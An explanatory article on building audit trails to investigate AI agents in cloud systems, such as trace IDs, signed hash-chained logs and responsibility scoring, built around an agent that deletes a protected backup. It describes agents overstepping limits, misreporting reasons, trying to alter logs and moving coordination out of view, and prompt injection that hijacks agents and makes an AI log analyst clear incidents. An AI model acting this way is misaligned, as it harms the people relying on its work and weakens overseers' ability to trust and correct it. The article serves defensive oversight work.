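AWS advises developers to pass trace identifiers along in queued messages and events, so the link survives when one part of an agent system leaves work for another to do later. Investigators can then query the combined logs for unusual patterns. AWS also recommends keeping every trace of security-critical operations but only a sample of routine ones. Sampling is sensible for monitoring performance, but every request from a session without a trace would look like the customer export, with no tool call to explain it. A company trying to detect subverted agents should keep all the traces of any agent that can delete files or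 read customer data.

AWS's FinOps Agent, a preview product that looks up cloud spending, shows how the join works in practice. According to AWS's *Monitoring and observability*, the agent's internal journal holds its reasoning, tool calls and conversations, which don't appear in CloudTrail. CloudTrail does record the agent's requests to other AWS services, under the agent's role and with a source identity for the user who started the work. An investigator can use that identity to find all the requests the agent made for a particular user. The identity doesn't separate one of the user's tasks from another, but CloudTrail also logs the start of each conversation and each turn within it, which helps match requests to tasks by time.

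Agents built on Amazon Bedrock have a more detailed trace. According to AWS's *Track agent's step-by-step reasoning process using trace*, the trace includes a session ID, the agent's version, its reasoning and the results of its API calls. If several agents work together, a "caller chain" lists every agent that forwarded the user's request, much as a delegation token can.

None of this covers a script that the agent wrote and ran. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a monitor that follows each program the agent starts, and each program those programs start in turn. An investigator with such a monitor could trace the unexplained read of the customer export to one of the agent's scripts, or rule that out. Matching IDs also doesn't solve a harder problem that the paper identifies, which is how to verify that a long series of system actions legitimately carries out an instruction given in ordinary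 language.

### Proof that nobody altered the record

An intruder, or the agent itself, might try to remove the trace entry for the November backup. A hash chain makes this detectable because each new record includes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents of the record before it. If somebody changes or removes an old record, the hash in the next record no longer matches the record before it. A digital signature adds evidence of which system wrote the record.

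*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) combines both methods in a format called the Agent Telemetry Protocol (ATP). The format is designed for the operational records that AI agents read when diagnosing faults, not for an agent's own trace, but it would protect a trace in the same way. In 500 trials, He and Yu changed stored data, removed records or cut off the end of the log, and the system detected every alteration. The cryptography should achieve this, so the result mainly shows that their software applies it correctly.

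The guarantee begins once a trusted system signs the record. He and Yu exclude machines an intruder already controls, stolen signing keys, and events that software omits before logging. If the agent's software wrote that the November backup was a duplicate when it wasn't, the false statement would pass every check, because the signature would prove only who wrote it and that nobody had changed it since.

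ATP also numbers its records, so a reader can tell whether a record was lost or never made. In 60 tests on healthy services, the system correctly confirmed that the log contained no fault. In 30 tests with lost data, it warned that the log was incomplete. A similar check on the agent trace would help with the customer export, because the investigator could rule out a lost entry. But the check couldn't show that the agent's software had recorded everything.

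*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) uses signed records of the messages that agents send each other to calculate how responsible each agent was for a bad outcome. Each agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it acted on. The software replays the incident with some messages removed to see whether the outcome changes. It also checks whether each agent broke a rule that the operator had registered.

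Suppose two agents each send a command, and either command alone would delete the backup. Removing just one would still leave the backup deleted, so a test that removes one command at a time would clear both agents. Audita looks for the smallest set of commands that would have to be removed together to prevent the deletion. Here that set contains both commands, and each agent gets a responsibility score of one half.

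The researchers tested this on groups of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems. They measured error as the total difference between the reported and true responsibility scores, so zero is perfect. A language model that read the log and named a culprit had an average error of 0.589. Audita's average error was 0.170 with access to the correct answers to the problems and 0.159 without it. The comparison favours Audita because the researchers defined the true scores with the same theory of responsibility that Audita uses. The other method could also name only one culprit, while nearly all the failures involved more than one agent.

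A separate test gives good reason to sign logs. The researchers added forged entries to unsigned logs and framed an innocent party in all 450 attempts. The same forgeries had no effect on the signed record because they failed verification.

Signing doesn't help against an agent that lies under its own key, as a hijacked storage agent would. Du and Chen acknowledge this. They also found that when 31% of the coordination between agents moved outside the recorded channel, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible to the system. The agents in OpenAI's July incident similarly left each other notes in a package store. Du and Chen's evidence all comes from simulations, and replays are exact only if the company can run the same model again under the same conditions.

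Audita's verdicts also depend heavily on the registered rules. When the researchers changed only the rules, the finding of fault reversed in about 70% of cases. Deleting the November backup was likewise wrong only because Maria had set a 90-day limit.

### Checking the agent's explanation

Investigators can test some of what an agent writes. If the agent wrote that it deleted the November backup because a later backup duplicated it, they can compare the two files' sizes and fingerprints, provided the company kept those records. A mismatch would show that the stated reason was false, though the agent may have believed it. Even if the files matched, the agent could have had another motive.

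OpenAI found that models in the 2026 incident sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs, but none of the attempts it observed changed what its graders or monitors received.

Something other than the model therefore needs to write the trace. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) assigns this job to the harness, the ordinary code that runs between model calls, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The harness writes each record and sends it to a store that the agent can't modify. The trace is then good evidence of what the agent read, wrote and did, but the reasons in it are still the model's own account.

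Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that ran a monitor over existing agent logs and found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Without a timestamp or a request ID, an investigator could not reliably join such a log to CloudTrail.

A trace that contains only tool calls also doesn't show what prompted them. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which planted text makes a developer's agent leak credentials and destroy a project's history. The logs contain only "a sequence of seemingly legitimate tool invocations." If that agent worked in a cloud account, each tool call could match an audit record, and the investigator would still need to know what the agent had read and where the text came from.

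Shah and Kathrotia propose recording every point at which information moves into, out of or within the agent system. One such point is compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation to fit in the model's working text. In one set of tests they cite, compaction kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. If a summary dropped Maria's 90-day limit, the agent might delete the November backup even if nobody had planted text and the agent had no aim of its own. A record of what the summary kept would show the omission, and the company could fix the software instead of searching for an attacker. In 240 test runs with deliberate faults, the researchers' records revealed causes and violations that logs of tool calls alone did not.

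With records this full, the investigator could rule several explanations in or out:

| Finding in the records | Most likely explanation for the November deletion |
|---|---|
| The agent read planted instructions just before it | Hijacking |
| A summary dropped the 90-day limit | A fault in the agent's software |
| The agent had the limit and wrote that it would ignore it | Misalignment |
| The agent had the limit and gave a plausible reason | A mistake or misalignment; the records can't separate them |

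The last case is the hardest. Better logging doesn't resolve it, and neither would a reasoning monitor like OpenAI's if the model never wrote down its plan. A company can still act without an answer. The agent has deleted a file it was told to keep, so somebody should stop it either way.

The harness can fail too. Shah and Kathrotia assume that nobody has compromised it and that the operator doesn't rewrite the log. They leave open how to handle actions through unlogged routes and attackers who flood the system with events. Joining the trace to CloudTrail helps with unlogged routes, because a request to AWS may still appear in the provider's record, but not if the agent acts entirely outside AWS.

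### Log text can hijack an AI analyst

A joined record of one long session may be too much for a person to read, so many companies will give it to an AI analyst. If planted text hijacked the storage agent, a full trace contains that text, and the analyst will read it too. The analyst will also read the caller-supplied fields in CloudTrail, which Manivannan and Alharthi proposed marking as untrusted.

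He and Yu measured the danger by planting instructions in web requests and error messages that an AI analyst would later read. The analyst followed the instructions and wrongly cleared the incident in 31 of 50 trials with logs in OpenTelemetry's text format, and in 39 of 50 with plain text logs. It never did so with ATP, which stores free text separately and gives the analyst structured fields and a reference it can use to open the text if needed.

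The analyst opened the stored text in only two of the 50 ATP trials. The result is good evidence for keeping text out of view, but it provides little evidence about whether an analyst can read hostile text safely. In a suspected hijacking, the analyst has to read the text because the planted instructions are the evidence. The rates may also differ for current models, since the main model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dates from 2024.

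A company can reduce the risk by dividing the work. Ordinary software, which doesn't interpret the text it reads as instructions, can match request IDs and list the requests that have no matching tool call. An AI analyst that has no permission to close an alert or change anything in the account can then read the suspicious passages, and a person can check its conclusion against the original records.

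### What to keep, and for how long

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to propose what a report on a compromised agent should contain. The list is preliminary and does not settle which items should be mandatory. The paper concentrates on attacks by outsiders, but suggests that the same description of an agent could serve for incidents that the AI itself caused. The next table applies the main items to the November backup.

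| Item to keep | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Messages between the user and the agent | Whether Maria set the 90-day limit |
| Reasoning text | What reason the agent gave |
| Tools used, with inputs and responses | Which file the agent chose, and whether the deletion succeeded |
| Data read and written, with its origin | Whether the agent read planted instructions, and who supplied them |
| Agent's identity and chain of delegation | Which agent acted, and who started the task |
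| Messages between agents | Whether another agent asked for the deletion |
| Autonomy allowed and actually used | Whether a person approved the deletion |

The list also includes the authentication tokens an agent used. An intruder could steal and use any working tokens a company stores, so the company would do better to store only an identifier or fingerprint for each one.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a similar record, including plans the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Under its recommendations, developers build the logging, and the organisations that deploy agents protect and monitor the logs. Where several agents work together, whoever operates the software that coordinates them must keep their records consistent. Otherwise, when a company buys agents from different suppliers, each supplier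 might keep a good trace that nobody can join to the others.

Under the EU's AI Act, organisations must keep certain logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short if an attacker compromises an agent gradually, for example by adding small pieces of false information to its memory. The rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and a storage agent may not count as high-risk, so many companies will have to decide for themselves how long to keep logs.

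A small operation can afford to store the text of its agent's model calls. If an agent makes 50 calls in a session, each with 100 kilobytes of text, that is about 5 megabytes per session, or 5 gigabytes a day for 1,000 sessions. At $0.50 per gigabyte, the price He and Yu give for sending data to AWS's log service, this would cost about $75 a month, plus storage and searches. A million such sessions a day would cost about $75,000 a month. Much of the text repeats from one call to the next, so storing each passage once would reduce the cost.

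ATP could make the operational records around the trace smaller. He and Yu report that its records averaged 18.4 bytes, 96.4% less than the 512.4 bytes in OpenTelemetry's text format, which repeats the field names in every record. Compared with OpenTelemetry's binary format, the saving was 87.6%. Neither figure would apply to long prompts and documents, which ATP stores separately. To use ATP, a company would have to change the software that produces its records.

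Privacy is a harder problem, because a full trace holds the same sensitive material as a model invocation log. Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing identifiers with keyed hashes, which are fingerprints that nobody can recreate without a secret key. Investigators could still match records that refer to the same item. The full text would go into an encrypted or restricted store for investigations that need it.

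Pustozerova and colleagues also distinguish the evidence a company keeps from what it discloses. An attacker might cause an incident to force a company to publish confidential details in its report. The storage company could tell a regulator that its agent deleted a backup after reading planted text, while keeping the customer file that contained the text private.
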